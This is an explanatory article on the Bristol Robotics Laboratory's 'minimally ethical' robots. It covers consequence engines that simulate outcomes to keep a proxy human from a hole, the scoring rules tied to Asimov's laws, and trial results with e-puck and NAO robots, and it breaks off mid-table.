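# Minimally ethical robots: using internal models of other agents to prevent harm to people

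## What is a minimally ethical robot?

A minimally ethical robot follows one or a few built-in rules about harm to others, with no claim to moral understanding. It simulates what it and the people near it are about to do, and when the simulation shows a person coming to harm, the robot acts to prevent it. Winfield, Blum and Liu first tested the idea at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England. In *Towards an ethical robot* (2014), they showed that a small wheeled robot could sometimes choose actions that compromised its own safety to keep a second robot from harm.

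Alan Winfield, the roboticist who led that work, gives the example of someone walking towards a hole in the pavement without looking where they are going. Most bystanders would intervene. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) says this is partly because they are good people, but also because they have "the cognitive machinery to predict the consequences of someone's actions". A bystander must both foresee the fall and care about preventing it. An engineer can replace the caring with a rule a few lines long, but prediction is harder to build.

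In the version that Winfield (2014) gave on his blog, a robot takes the bystander's place. The robot is heading for the hole, and so is a human on its right. It can stand still, turn left, go straight ahead or turn right. Going straight ahead would take it into the hole and turning right would probably cause a collision, so a robot that considers only its own safety should stand still or turn left. Both actions are safe for the robot, but in either case the human falls into the hole.

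Suppose the robot can also predict the human's path. Each of the four actions now has two outcomes, one for the robot and one for the human, and in three of the four the human ends up in the hole. If the robot turns right, it bumps into her at low speed before she reaches the edge, so the turn that looked like a mistake is now the best action. *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, a set of workshop slides (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015), reduces the problem to asking which action would lead to the least harm to the human. The robot's body and its list of actions are the same as before. The designers have added only a prediction of what will happen to the human and a criterion for choosing between actions based on it.

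### Controllers, simulators and internal models

Every robot has a controller, the program that reads the sensors, selects the next action and drives the motors. A simple controller does not need to predict anything. When the sensors detect an obstacle, it turns the robot away. A simulator is separate software that creates a virtual world with its own physics, where roboticists test a controller before running it on a real robot. Simulators were standard laboratory tools well before 2014. The Bristol group needed one that the robot could use while moving, and Winfield recalls realising that the technology was already "mature and commonplace in robotics research".

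A simulation that a robot uses in this way is called an internal model. *Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) defines the term as "a mechanism for internally representing both the system itself and its current environment". A robot with an internal model can simulate what would happen if it took each action open to it, and compare the results before it moves. A component called the consequence engine runs these simulations and scores the results. The model is called internal because of its role, and it need not run on the robot itself. In the first experiments, the simulator ran on a laptop that exchanged data with the robot over WiFi, because the robot's own computer was too weak.

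In control engineering, "internal model" has an older meaning. It refers to a mathematical model of the machine being controlled, typically a set of differential equations, in which the outside world appears only as a source of disturbances. The simulation that Winfield and colleagues used covers both the robot and its surroundings, including the hole and anyone walking towards it. A model of the robot alone could not represent the fact that somebody else is about to fall.

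Every simulation simplifies, so sensors and motors perform differently in a simulator than in the world. Roboticists call this difference the "reality gap". It affects how a minimally ethical robot treats people, because an error in the robot's forecast can lead to a needless collision or a missed rescue.

To test the idea without endangering anyone, the Bristol group used a second robot, the H-robot, as a proxy for a human. It could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. The robot with the consequence engine and the ethical rule was called the A-robot, after Isaac Asimov. The hole was a patch of ordinary floor whose position the experimenters gave to the A-robot. This setup makes the experiment clean, but it removes most of what makes real people hard to predict.

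### Asimov's laws and harm through inaction

Engineers usually understand robot safety as preventing harm that the robot itself might do, such as running into people or dropping things on them. A robot can meet every ordinary standard of safety and still allow harm through inaction, which is harm that it did not cause but could have prevented. The robot did not dig the hole in the pavement, for example, and the human would fall in even if the robot were switched off.

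Wallach and Allen (2009) note in *Moral Machines* that engineers often think a robot in a difficult situation should "just stop and wait for a human to resolve the problem". That is sensible when the danger comes from the robot's own movement, but in the example with the hole, stopping is one of the three actions after which the human falls.

Asimov, the science fiction writer, had put both kinds of harm into a single rule decades earlier. His Three Laws of Robotics, which first appeared together in the 1942 story "Runaround", stand in order of priority:

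1. A robot must not injure a person or, "through inaction", let a person be harmed.
2. It must do what people tell it to do, unless that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, as long as doing so conflicts with neither of the other two.

Asimov credited the inaction clause to a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough, which says that people must not kill but need not strive "officiously to keep alive". In his story "Little Lost Robot", the clause causes needless rescues, but removing it creates a worse problem. People in the story work for short spells in radiation that is harmless to them at that dose but ruinous to robots, and the robots keep wrecking themselves trying to rescue people who are in no danger. The makers respond by building some robots with only the ban on injuring people. A character then realizes that such a robot could let go of a heavy weight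 above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it.

If the human is equally safe whatever the Bristol robot does, the robot keeps to actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least unsafe for the human. Winfield notes that this closely matches Asimov's First and Third Laws. The robot normally avoids colliding with people, but it accepts a collision if that keeps someone out of the hole, and it puts human safety before its own.

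The Bristol rule matches Asimov's laws less closely than it seems to, though. Read literally, the First Law forbids both injuring a person and standing by while one is harmed, and it does not rank the two when a bump is the only way to prevent a fall. The Bristol rule ranks them by comparing how bad each outcome would be for the person. It has no counterpart to the Second Law. It does not consider what the person wants, so telling the robot to keep away would have no effect.

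### Where the idea came from

The idea of looking ahead with an internal model comes from John Holland, a computer scientist best known for inventing genetic algorithms, a search method modelled on evolution. In a survey of his work, Forrest and Mitchell (2016) describe internal models as central to his theory of adaptation. Holland held that every adaptive system uses them to cope with "perpetual novelty". The model can be tacit, as in a bacterium that swims up a chemical gradient, or explicit, as in an animal that learns from experience. Winfield's papers take one sentence from Holland, who wrote in 1992 that an internal model lets a system "look ahead to the future consequences of current actions" before committing itself to those actions.

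The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained why an internal model is useful by imagining a tower of creatures, each floor better than the one below at finding out what works. Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection, so individuals cannot adapt. Skinnerian creatures learn, but only by physically trying actions. Popperian creatures try actions in an internal model first and discard the bad ones. Winfield counts a robot with an internal model as Popperian. Such a robot has an advantage near a hole, because a Skinnerian robot would have to let somebody fall in to learn that falling in is bad.

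Robots that simulated themselves already existed. In 2006 Josh Bongard and colleagues at Cornell University described a four-legged machine that worked out the shape of its own body by moving and checking its sensor readings against candidate models. When it lost part of a leg, it revised the model and found a different way to walk. Winfield and colleagues point out that the model included only the robot, not its environment.

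In *Use Your Illusion*, also from 2006, Vaughan and Zuluaga gave a mobile robot a simulation of both. They recommended this "in-the-head rehearsal" especially for tasks with a high risk of robot "death", because a failure in simulation is informative and harmless. Winfield and colleagues regard the work as perhaps the first experimental proof that a robot can use a model of itself to anticipate and avoid unsafe actions, though it addressed only the robot's own safety.

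Robots with internal simulators date back to before 2006. *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator* lists several earlier systems, including MURPHY, in which a neural network controlled a robot arm and planned its movements offline with an internal simulator. Winfield told Create Digital, an Australian engineering magazine, that the simulator inside the robot was "not a new idea" and that his group's contribution was to make it work in real time.

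The ethical half of the design draws most on the work of Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who argued that product safety is too narrow a standard for the machines engineers were beginning to build. Designers can list the ways a toaster might hurt someone and guard against each, but they can't do this for a multipurpose robot that operates far from them and responds flexibly to whatever it meets. Wallach and Allen concluded that such a machine must itself be "cognisant" of the harm its actions might do and select its actions accordingly. They set aside whether a machine could be genuinely ethical and saw the engineering task as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents.

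Both of Winfield's 2014 papers quote this argument, and the Bristol robot implements it almost literally. The simulation supplies the knowledge, and the rule selects the action. But Wallach and Allen were writing in that passage about the consequences of a machine's own actions, which on its face implies no duty to rescue anybody. The Bristol design extends the argument to rescue by including "stand still" in the list of actions. The simulation then predicts what will happen to the human if the robot does nothing, and the rule can reject that option.

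### What the word "ethical" claims

Work of this kind belongs to machine ethics, which is about rules for machines to follow. Winfield distinguishes it from robot ethics, which is about the people who design, sell and use robots. For example, robot ethics covers whether a company may sell a toy robot that records children, while machine ethics covers whether the toy should block a toddler's way to the stairs.

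Winfield thinks robot ethics is much more urgent than machine ethics, because driverless cars and smart toys already raise its questions. A large community is working on standards for robot ethics, while machine ethics remains basic research by a small group of scholars. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had equipped robots with even limited moral principles, the Bristol project and one by Susan and Michael Anderson. In July 2025 Winfield wrote that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use and that he expected none for some years.

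His introductory book on robotics stated flatly that robots cannot be ethical. Two years later, in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he wrote that he had changed his mind and credited his collaborator Michael Fisher for "doggedly arguing" with him. He now thought a robot could be "at least minimally ethical", but conceded that a robot with a subset of Asimov's laws probably would not satisfy a moral philosopher.

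In the 2014 paper, Winfield and colleagues write that implementing part of Asimov's laws does not make a robot "ethical in any formal sense", meaning a sense that an ethicist might accept. They claim only a possible route towards engineering a minimally ethical robot. In the World Economic Forum video *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), Winfield uses "ethical zombie" for a machine that behaves ethically because its programmers made it so, not because it chooses to. In *Professor Alan Winfield*, an interview for the electronics magazine Elektor, he says that being programmed to behave ethically "does not mean you are not ethical", though he grants that people can choose how to behave and his robots cannot.

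Winfield thinks even robots this limited could be useful. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, argues instead that because of these limits, the responsible course is to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence and an understanding of the social setting. Her objection is weak in the case of the hole in the pavement, where the robot only has to rank a fall as worse than a bump, but it is much stronger where people could reasonably disagree about what counts as harm.

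## How does the robot work out that someone is about to be harmed?

Twice a second, the consequence engine copies the current situation into a simulated world, tries each action the robot could take, and records what would happen to the robot and anyone nearby over the next ten seconds. If the simulated human ends up in the simulated hole, the engine treats the real human as in danger.

### From tracking to a choice of action

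Each cycle starts with a component that Winfield, Blum and Liu call the object tracker-localiser. It works out the positions of the robot and the objects around it, and the speed and direction of anything that moves. The engine uses the speed and direction to extend each path into the future.

These measurements set the starting state of the internal simulator, which has three parts. The world model contains the walls, the hole and any moving people or robots. The robot model reproduces the robot's body, sensors and motors. The third part is a copy of the robot's real controller, which makes the simulated robot react as the real one would.

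Ordinary robot simulators already contain all of this, but Winfield lists further requirements for using one as a robot's internal model. The simulator must accept a starting state that matches the real world at that moment. It must run one action for a fixed time, stop, return to exactly the same starting state and run the next action. It must also record how each run ended in a form that another program can score. The comparison is fair because every run begins with the human in the same place and walking the same way. If she falls in one run but not in another, the robot's action made the difference.

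After each run, the action evaluator converts the physical result into numbers for the danger to the robot and to the human. The safety/ethical logic then uses those numbers to determine which actions to prefer. Because the two components are separate, engineers can change the values without changing the physics. In *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield explains that a "bad" consequence could be one that is unsafe, is unethical, or breaks a standard such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots.

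Once the engine has tested every action, it sends them all, each with a weight, to the action selection mechanism in the robot's controller, which picks one and carries it out.

### Why the engine runs beside the controller

The e-puck, the small wheeled robot in the first experiments, can drive around without a consequence engine. Its controller runs ten times a second, while the engine takes half a second to finish a cycle. If the engine were part of the control loop, the robot would have to wait for thirty simulations before every motor command. Instead, the engine runs in parallel and adjusts the controller's choice whenever it has a new result, while the robot keeps moving and avoiding obstacles.

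Winfield compares the engine to a governor, because in its basic form it only rules actions out. In a simpler example of his, a robot has a wall to its left and a hole straight ahead, with nobody else around. In simulation, turning left ends in a collision with the wall and going straight ends in the hole, while turning right and standing still are both safe. The engine, which needs no information about the robot's task, sends the two safe actions to the controller without choosing between them. The controller needs no information about the hole, and it picks the right turn because that brings the robot closer to its destination.

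Winfield bases a safety argument on this division of labour. If the engine misclassifies a safe action as unsafe, the robot is only more cautious than necessary. If it misclassifies an unsafe action as safe, the robot may carry out that action, but it could have done the same without the engine. He concludes that adding the engine cannot make a robot less safe, so any assurance engineers already have about the controller still holds.

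The argument fails when both mistakes happen at once. Suppose the controller would have turned left, which is safe, but the engine wrongly rules out the left turn and wrongly approves a right turn. The robot then turns right and runs into a danger it would have avoided without the engine.

The argument is weaker still for an ethical robot, because rescuing someone takes more than ruling out actions. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, accepts that the engine may also recommend new actions, such as one to prevent an accident. If the engine wrongly predicts a fall, the robot drives into the path of somebody who was never in danger, which it would not have done without the engine. So an engineer who adds the ethical rule to a robot with a proven controller still has to show that the combination is safe.

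### Scoring the outcomes

An engine that labels actions only as safe or unsafe has nothing to offer when all of them are unsafe. Winfield's solution was to grade the danger, so that the engine can at least identify the least bad action. In the example with the hole, Winfield and colleagues use 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. They chose the numbers as an illustration and did not measure them. Each action gets one score for the robot and one for the human:

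| Robot's action | Robot's score | Human's score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the human falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the human falls |

The safety/ethical logic then applies the Bristol rule. If the human's score is the same for every action, the logic outputs the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it outputs the actions with the lowest score for the human.

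The human's scores in this table are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because they differ, the second part of the rule applies. The lowest score, 4, belongs to "ahead right", so the robot turns right. It doesn't consider its own scores in this decision. If the robot were too far away to reach the human in time, her score would be 10 in every row. The first part of the rule would then apply, and the robot would protect itself by turning left or standing still.

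Read literally, the rule can send the robot into the hole for no reason, in a case this table does not show. If the human is standing still on the robot's right, in no danger from the hole, turning right would still bump into her, so her scores are 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because these scores are not all the same, the engine outputs every action that scores 0 for her, including "ahead", which takes the robot into the hole. The rule needs a tie-break that chooses the best actions for the robot from those that are equally good for the human. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) includes one in its logical restatement of the engine, which filters the actions first for the human and then for the robot. With that addition, the rule protects the robot whenever doing so does not make the human worse off, as Asimov's Third Law requires.

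### Human first or lowest total?

In 2025, Winfield went through the same table and wrote that the scores let the robot choose "ahead right" as the least unsafe outcome for the proxy human, which is the 2014 rule. But he then added, "The lowest combined outcome values." That suggests a different rule, in which the robot adds its own score to the human's and picks the smallest total. The totals are 10 for "ahead left", 20 for "ahead", 8 for "ahead right" and 10 for "stand still", so the robot turns right under this rule too.

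Whether the two rules agree depends on the score chosen for a collision. If a collision scored 6 for each party, turning right would total 12, and a robot that minimised the total would stand still or turn left while the human fell. A robot following the human-first rule would still turn right, because the human would score 6 in a collision and 10 in a fall.

The two rules can also disagree without any change to the scores. In an invented example, a person is stepping backwards towards a robot at the edge of a hole. The robot can move out of the way and fall in, which scores 10 for the robot and 0 for the person. Or it can stay put and let the person bump into it, which scores 4 for the person and, because the robot is sturdy, 0 for the robot. The robot falls in if it follows the human-first rule, since 0 is better than 4 for the person, but stays put if it chooses the lowest total, since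 4 is less than 10.

Many people would probably prefer the bump here, because wrecking an expensive machine to spare someone a knock seems excessive and a robot at the bottom of a hole cannot help anybody else. But adding the scores treats a point of damage to the robot as equal to a point of harm to a person, even though a 10 means death or serious injury for the person and only a repair bill for the robot. The robot would therefore let someone be hurt whenever the damage to itself would score slightly higher than the harm to them.

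A weighted total lies between the two rules. If the human's score counts more than 2.5 times as much as the robot's, the robot in the invented case accepts the fall, because 2.5 times 4 is 10. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, a weight of 11 always gives the same choice as the human-first rule with its tie-break, because a one-point difference for the human then outweighs the largest possible difference for the robot. Dennis and colleagues report that the Bristol group's real robot used a weighted sum, with weights that reproduced the human-first veto. Winfield's remark about combined values may simply reflect that implementation.

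### Thirty actions every half second

Four actions are enough for an example on paper, but a real robot can move in any direction and needs a finer choice. The number of actions it can consider depends on how fast the simulator runs. The Bristol group used Stage, an open-source simulator that models robots in two dimensions, and it ran at about 600 times real time. In the half second between updates it could therefore simulate

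0.5 s × 600 = 300 s

of robot movement. Winfield and colleagues call this the simulation budget. They decided to look 10 seconds ahead for each action, which allowed 300 ÷ 10 = 30 actions per cycle. Scoring the results took so little time by comparison that they left it out of the calculation.

In 10 seconds, the ethical robot could travel at most 1 m, and the robot playing the human covered 0.7 m. The engine could therefore predict a fall into the 60 cm by 60 cm hole when the robot playing the human was still about one hole's width from the edge.

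Looking further ahead means testing fewer actions. With the same computing budget, a 15-second forecast would leave room for 20 actions. A 5-second forecast would allow 60, but the proxy human would already be within 35 cm of the hole when the engine first predicted a fall, and the robot might not get there in time. Even with a faster computer, a forecast can be too long. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, point out that almost any action leads to danger if the simulation runs for long enough. A robot that looked infinitely far ahead would find every option unsafe and stop moving.

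Blum and colleagues used the same engine to steer a robot along a corridor full of other moving robots, and made better use of the simulation budget. Their robot ignored destinations and robots outside an "attention area" around itself. It also varied the length of each forecast between 7.5 and 15 seconds. When an action proved safe, the engine extended the forecast for that action by 50% in the next cycle. When an action led to danger, the engine shortened the forecast by 20% and immediately ran it again. With these changes, the engine needed only about nine simulations per cycle.

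Thirty simulations cover very little of what a robot could do, because in each one the robot sticks to a single action for the full 10 seconds. A real robot can switch actions every half second, or 20 times in that period. With 30 options each time, there are 30^20 possible sequences, which is more than 10^29. Blum and colleagues describe this growth in the number of sequences as an unsolved problem for robots with more complex behaviour. Their engine avoids it by simulating only the simplest sequences and starting again half a second later.

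The budget also depends heavily on the robot's body. An e-puck has two wheels and moves on a flat floor. Winfield cites ECCE-Robot, a humanoid whose body imitates human anatomy. Its internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real-time speed on a workstation, so half a second of computing would simulate only an eighth of a second of movement, which is too little to test even one action.

### From the table to potential functions

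Winfield and colleagues had a budget of 30 actions and defined each action as a move to a particular point on the floor. They arranged the points in a 6 by 5 grid over a 1 m by 1 m area around the hole and the goal, with some of the points inside the hole. A grid of the same density over the whole 2.2 m by 1.8 m arena would have had roughly a hundred points, about three times the budget.

The robots can be in too many positions for anyone to score each one by hand, so the group used potential functions, which assign a number to every point in space. The robot moves towards better values. Roboticists often use such functions for navigation, giving the goal the lowest value and obstacles high values.

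The e-puck used two functions. One depended on the distance to the goal and drew the robot towards it. By itself, this function would have driven the robot into the hole, which the experimenters had deliberately placed in the way. The engine prevented that by simulating the move to each grid point and penalising the moves that ended in the hole. The other function was stronger and drew the robot towards a proxy human. It was zero unless the simulation showed that the proxy human was in danger. The group notes that the robot could have managed without this second function but reacted much faster with it.

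At each of the 30 points, the engine added the two functions to get a basic value for the action. The safety/ethical logic then took account of the predicted danger to every robot. Dennis and colleagues describe the result as a weighted sum of four things: how close the action brings the robot to its goal, whether it puts the robot in danger, whether it leaves a human in danger, and how close it brings the robot to the humans. The robot took the action with the highest sum, whereas lower scores are better in the table. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) gives a similar list, but treats danger as a matter of degree, scoring how close the robot and the humans come to it.

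The weights need to make the penalty for danger outweigh any reward for progress towards the goal. In Blum and colleagues' corridor, a typical penalty for a dangerous action was 100 times the highest value any action could earn for progress. If progress earns at most 1 point, a dangerous move right next to the goal scores −99 and a safe move that makes no progress scores 0, so the robot always chooses the safe move. The engine keeps dangerous moves as options, so the robot can still choose one if every move is dangerous.

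One part of the table has no clear counterpart in this system. The e-puck's scores included no extra penalty for coming close to another robot in normal operation, because the robots' infrared sensors already prevented collisions. When the ethical robot drove into the proxy human's path, the proxy human detected an obstacle and turned away. Winfield confirms that the 4 in the table stood for "simple obstacle avoidance, so no collision at all". The experiment therefore shows a robot leaving its route to intercept someone, but not weighing a real injury against a worse one, which is the harder part of the original example.

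### What the experimenters simplified

The laptop that ran Stage also ran the engine and the action selection, which cut network traffic and made data easier to record. The e-puck's own computer only carried out simple commands such as going straight, moving to a point, avoiding obstacles and stopping. A more powerful robot could run the same software onboard. Battery life, heat and unreliable networks would matter much more outside the laboratory.

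The experiment simplified perception even more. A Vicon motion capture system used external cameras to track reflective markers on the robots. The ethical robot received everyone's position from this system, with almost no error, as if from its own sensors. A robot in a street or a hospital would have to find people with its own cameras, and people do not wear markers. Blum and colleagues add that the software for this needs a lot of computing power, so running it on the same processor as the simulator would leave less for simulation.

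The experimenters also fixed the world model in advance. If someone had moved the virtual hole during a run without reprogramming the simulator, the robot would have kept protecting people from the hole's old location. One of the design's main attractions was Winfield's hope that a robot with an internal model could respond safely to hazards its designers had never anticipated, as long as it could perceive them. The 2014 experiments did not test this, because the e-puck could not perceive any new hazard.

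Finally, the engine modelled the proxy human as continuing in a straight line at its current speed. Winfield adds that the other agent continues on its path unless an obstacle gets in the way. Without that exception, the simulator could never predict that stepping in front of someone would turn them aside. He compares this to the way a pedestrian might anticipate the path of a person staring at a phone. The assumption is sensible for someone who is not paying attention, but people who have noticed the hole will stop or walk around it, and a robot needs a better model of people to distinguish them from those who haven't.

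### How frequent updates reduce the reality gap

To measure the reality gap between simulated and real robots, Blum and colleagues let six e-pucks drive around an arena for 489 seconds and compared their recorded paths with the simulator's predictions. For all but the shortest forecasts, the typical error grew steadily with forecast length, even as a share of the distance travelled. They attributed most of this error to the tracking system, whose coordinates they had set up about 3 degrees out of line with the arena, and much less to the simulator.

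The engine handles such errors by discarding its forecasts every half second, taking new measurements and simulating everything again from the current positions. If the tracker gets the human's direction wrong by 5 degrees when she is 70 cm from the hole, the forecast is off by about 6 cm at the edge, which could decide whether she appears to fall in or walk past. When she is 10 cm away, the same mistake shifts the forecast by less than 1 cm. Winfield and colleagues report that the error shrank in this way as the ethical robot approached the proxy human, so the ethical robot reached it reliably even though the proxy human did not drive in a perfectly straight line.

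Frequent updates have limits. A forecast becomes accurate only as the event gets closer, when the robot has less time to act on it. New measurements also correct only the starting position, so if the simulator contains a wrong assumption about how people behave, the engine repeats that mistake in every cycle until the person does something else. Because the engine does not store its last decision, it can also abandon a rescue halfway through, as happened in some runs with two proxy humans.

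A more detailed simulation would narrow the gap but run more slowly, so the engine could test fewer actions. Winfield suggested a simulator that adjusts its level of detail to the hazard. He also proposed that the robot run its engine only when something nearby starts to move, and slow down at that moment so the simulation has time to finish.

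## What happened when the robots were tested?

In the 2014 trials, the A-robot stayed out of the hole in every run. Whenever a single H-robot headed for the hole, the A-robot blocked it in time. When two H-robots headed for the hole together, it saved neither in 14 of 33 runs. The Bristol group later repeated the rescue with humanoid robots that could take orders, and students in Norway repeated it in a simulation where the robot could not tell where the person was going.

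### One proxy human

Winfield and colleagues first tested the A-robot alone, placing the hole between it and its goal. The robot drove around the edge and reached its goal every time. This trial tested only self-protection, but it also showed the path the robot takes when it has nobody to rescue.

The second trial used the same start and goal but added an H-robot pointing at the hole. In snapshots from one run, the A-robot was still on its usual route after 2.4 seconds. At 4.0 seconds the consequence engine predicted that the H-robot would fall in, and the A-robot turned towards it. At 5.6 seconds the A-robot was in the H-robot's path, and the H-robot's obstacle avoidance steered it away from the hole. The A-robot then returned to its route and reached its goal at 14.8 seconds.

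The A-robot's paths in the two trials matched at the beginning and at the end. It left its route only while its engine predicted harm to the H-robot. This is better evidence for the design than the rescues alone, because a robot that simply followed the H-robot around might also have kept it out of the hole.

Winfield reports a 100% success rate in the second trial. But the group describes the runs only as "a number of experiments", so we can infer little from that rate about how rare failures would be.

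### Two proxy humans

Winfield recalls that the group had already started writing the paper when they felt they needed more than "we built it and it works just fine". They added a second H-robot, called H2. They pointed both H-robots at the hole from the same distance and arranged the start so that the A-robot would detect the danger to both at about the same time.

| H-robots rescued | Runs | Share of the 33 runs |
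|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

The A-robot rescued at least one H-robot in 19 of 33 runs, or about 58%. In total, it saved 22 of the 66 H-robots that headed for the hole. According to Winfield, there was clearly time to rescue one of the two H-robots in each run. A robot that chose either one at the start and stuck with it should have saved at least 33.

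Videos show that the failed runs went wrong when the A-robot started towards one H-robot, almost immediately detected the danger to the other, and turned towards that one instead. Winfield calls this dithering. He first wrote that the robot "changes its mind", but after a reader objected, he agreed that it has no mind and said instead that it changes its decision.

In one failed run, the A-robot detected danger to both H-robots at 5.7 seconds, was still undecided at 7.6 seconds, and had missed its chance by the 10.5-second mark. In the second trial, it took only 1.6 seconds from detection to interception. The distances differed between the two trials, but the 4.8 seconds that passed after detection in the failed run were enough for nine or ten complete forecasts.

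Those repeated forecasts contributed to the problem because the engine does not store its last decision and its scores do not reward the robot for finishing a rescue it has begun. When H and H2 are almost equally close to the hole, a small change in their measured positions can reverse the robot's choice of which one to rescue.

### Why noise helped

Winfield and colleagues were surprised that the A-robot rescued either H-robot in the third trial, because if the two had been perfectly matched, nothing would have led the engine to select one over the other. The researchers attribute the successes to noise, the small accidental differences between runs. The robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment.

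The engine updates only every half second, so a small difference in the H-robots' positions could affect which one the A-robot tried to rescue. If H was slightly ahead of H2, one forecast might show H falling into the hole while H2 still appeared safe. Until the next forecast, the A-robot had only H to rescue, so it set off towards H. Sometimes this head start was enough for it to turn H away. It then faced the same task as in the second trial, with less time left, and in three runs it reached H2 as well.

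The 58% depends heavily on how closely the experimenters matched the two H-robots, so it does not measure how good the A-robot is at rescuing people. If they had released H2 two seconds after H, the A-robot would probably have rescued at least one far more often, with no change to its software.

### Why the group added no tie-breaking rule

Winfield and colleagues could have programmed the A-robot to prefer one H-robot when the scores were equal. They decided against it because such a rule "should be determined on ethical rather than engineering grounds". Winfield adds that they wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma.

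The first reason is convincing for leaving out a rule that ranks people, such as one that puts a child before an adult, but less convincing for leaving the dithering in place. Choosing whom to save is an ethical question, but making the robot finish a rescue it has begun is mostly an engineering one, and almost any ethical rule would need the robot to do so. Leaving the rule out was not neutral either, since both H-robots ended up in the hole in 14 runs.

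Asimov had already described a solution in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, which a reader of Winfield's post quoted. A robot that must choose between two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to its choice. This does not require anybody to decide whose life matters more, and it would have prevented the changes of direction that wasted the A-robot's time.

### Humanoid robots that take orders

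In 2015 the Bristol group switched from e-pucks to NAO robots, small humanoids made by Aldebaran. Winfield (2015), in *Towards ethical robots*, explains that e-pucks are "not ideal" for research on how people and robots interact. The two robots have almost nothing in common, so his colleague Dieter Vanderelst rebuilt the consequence engine from scratch. The new version, called the ethical layer, is a separate control layer that checks proposed behaviour before the robot carries it out.

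In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) tested the layer with a blue A-robot and a red H-robot. Two small tables marked locations A and B in a 3 m by 2.5 m arena, and the experimenters designated one location as dangerous. At the start of a trial, the H-robot could say "Go to location A" or "Go to location B", and the A-robot used speech recognition to turn the command into a new goal. These commands introduced Asimov's Second Law, which concerns obeying orders.

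About once a second, the layer compared up to five destinations for the A-robot: the two tables and three points on the path it expected the H-robot to take. It ignored any point that the H-robot would reach first. The e-puck's engine had compared about 30 actions. Vanderelst and Winfield defend the short list by citing research in which people seemed to consider no more than two or three strategies at a time.

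The A-robot could walk at about 8 cm per second and the H-robot at about 3 cm per second, a difference the experimenters introduced to make interception easier. This made the A-robot about 2.7 times as fast as the H-robot, compared with at most 1.4 times in the e-puck trials. Extra speed can make up for some indecision. In *could we make a moral machine*, Winfield presents a video of a NAO facing two robots in danger, with a caption that calls it "our indecisive robot" but says it can save both.

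### Four experiments on Asimov's laws

Vanderelst and Winfield designed four experiments to test whether the A-robot would put human safety first, obedience second and its own survival last. They used the same code throughout and changed only the robots' starting goals, the order given and the dangerous location.

The first experiment tested self-preservation. The A-robot's initial goal was location B, which was dangerous. The H-robot stood still and gave no order. The ethical layer overrode the goal and sent the A-robot to location A.

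The second experiment was the same except that the H-robot ordered the A-robot to go to B. This time, the A-robot walked towards the danger. The first experiment had shown that it could detect this danger, so the order must have caused the change.

The third experiment tested human safety. Location A was dangerous and the H-robot was walking towards it, while the A-robot was on its way to B. The A-robot changed course and blocked the H-robot's path, for which it had to go closer to the danger than the H-robot did. Once the H-robot had stopped, the A-robot went on to B.

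The fourth experiment added an order to the third. The H-robot told the A-robot to go to B and then walked towards the danger at A. The A-robot put off the order, stopped the H-robot, and only then went to B. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), a preprint of the same work, also describes a control version in which A was safe. In that version, the A-robot left the H-robot alone and went to B as ordered, even though B was dangerous. So the danger to the H-robot made the A-robot put off the order.

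Vanderelst and Winfield plot five trials for each of the first three experiments and don't state how many they ran for the fourth. Five successes in a row show that the software can produce the behaviour, but they are weak evidence that it does so reliably. A robot that failed 40% of the time would still succeed in all five trials about 8% of the time (0.6^5 ≈ 0.08).

### How the layer weighs safety against orders

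The ethical layer scores safety instead of danger, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each destination it considers, it predicts how far each robot will end up from the dangerous location. It then converts that distance, d, in metres, into a safety score:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The score is 1 / (1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08, at the danger point, where d is 0. It rises to 0.5 at 25 cm, about 0.92 at 50 cm, and more than 0.99 at 1 m. Most of the change happens within half a metre of the danger, so moving from 2 m to 3 m away makes almost no difference. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and report that other values give similar results.

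The layer also gives each option an order score. This is 1 if the A-robot carries out the order, −1 if it disregards the order, and 0 if there is no order. It then combines the scores into a single number, the desirability of the option:

- If the H-robot's safety score is above 0.75, desirability = A-robot's safety + 0.75 × order score.
- If the H-robot's safety score is 0.75 or below, desirability = H-robot's safety.

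A score of 0.75 corresponds to a distance of about 36 cm. If the layer predicts that the H-robot will end up closer to the danger than that, it ignores both the order and the A-robot's own safety. Otherwise, it treats the H-robot as safe and weighs the order against the danger to the A-robot. Because the order score can be 1 or −1, obeying instead of disobeying adds 1.5 to the desirability. The A-robot's own safety can change the desirability by at most 1, so the order outweighs it.

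In the last step, the layer imposes the best option only if its desirability is at least 0.2 higher than that of the next best. Vanderelst and Winfield added this margin to keep the robot from switching back and forth over differences too small to matter.

The table applies these formulas to the main choice in each experiment. The assumptions are that a blocking A-robot stops 50 cm from the danger, that the H-robot stops 50 cm behind the A-robot, and that every other robot is either at the danger point or far from it.

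| Experiment | Option | H-robot's safety | A-robot's safety | Order score | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | Go to dangerous B | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| | Go to safe A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
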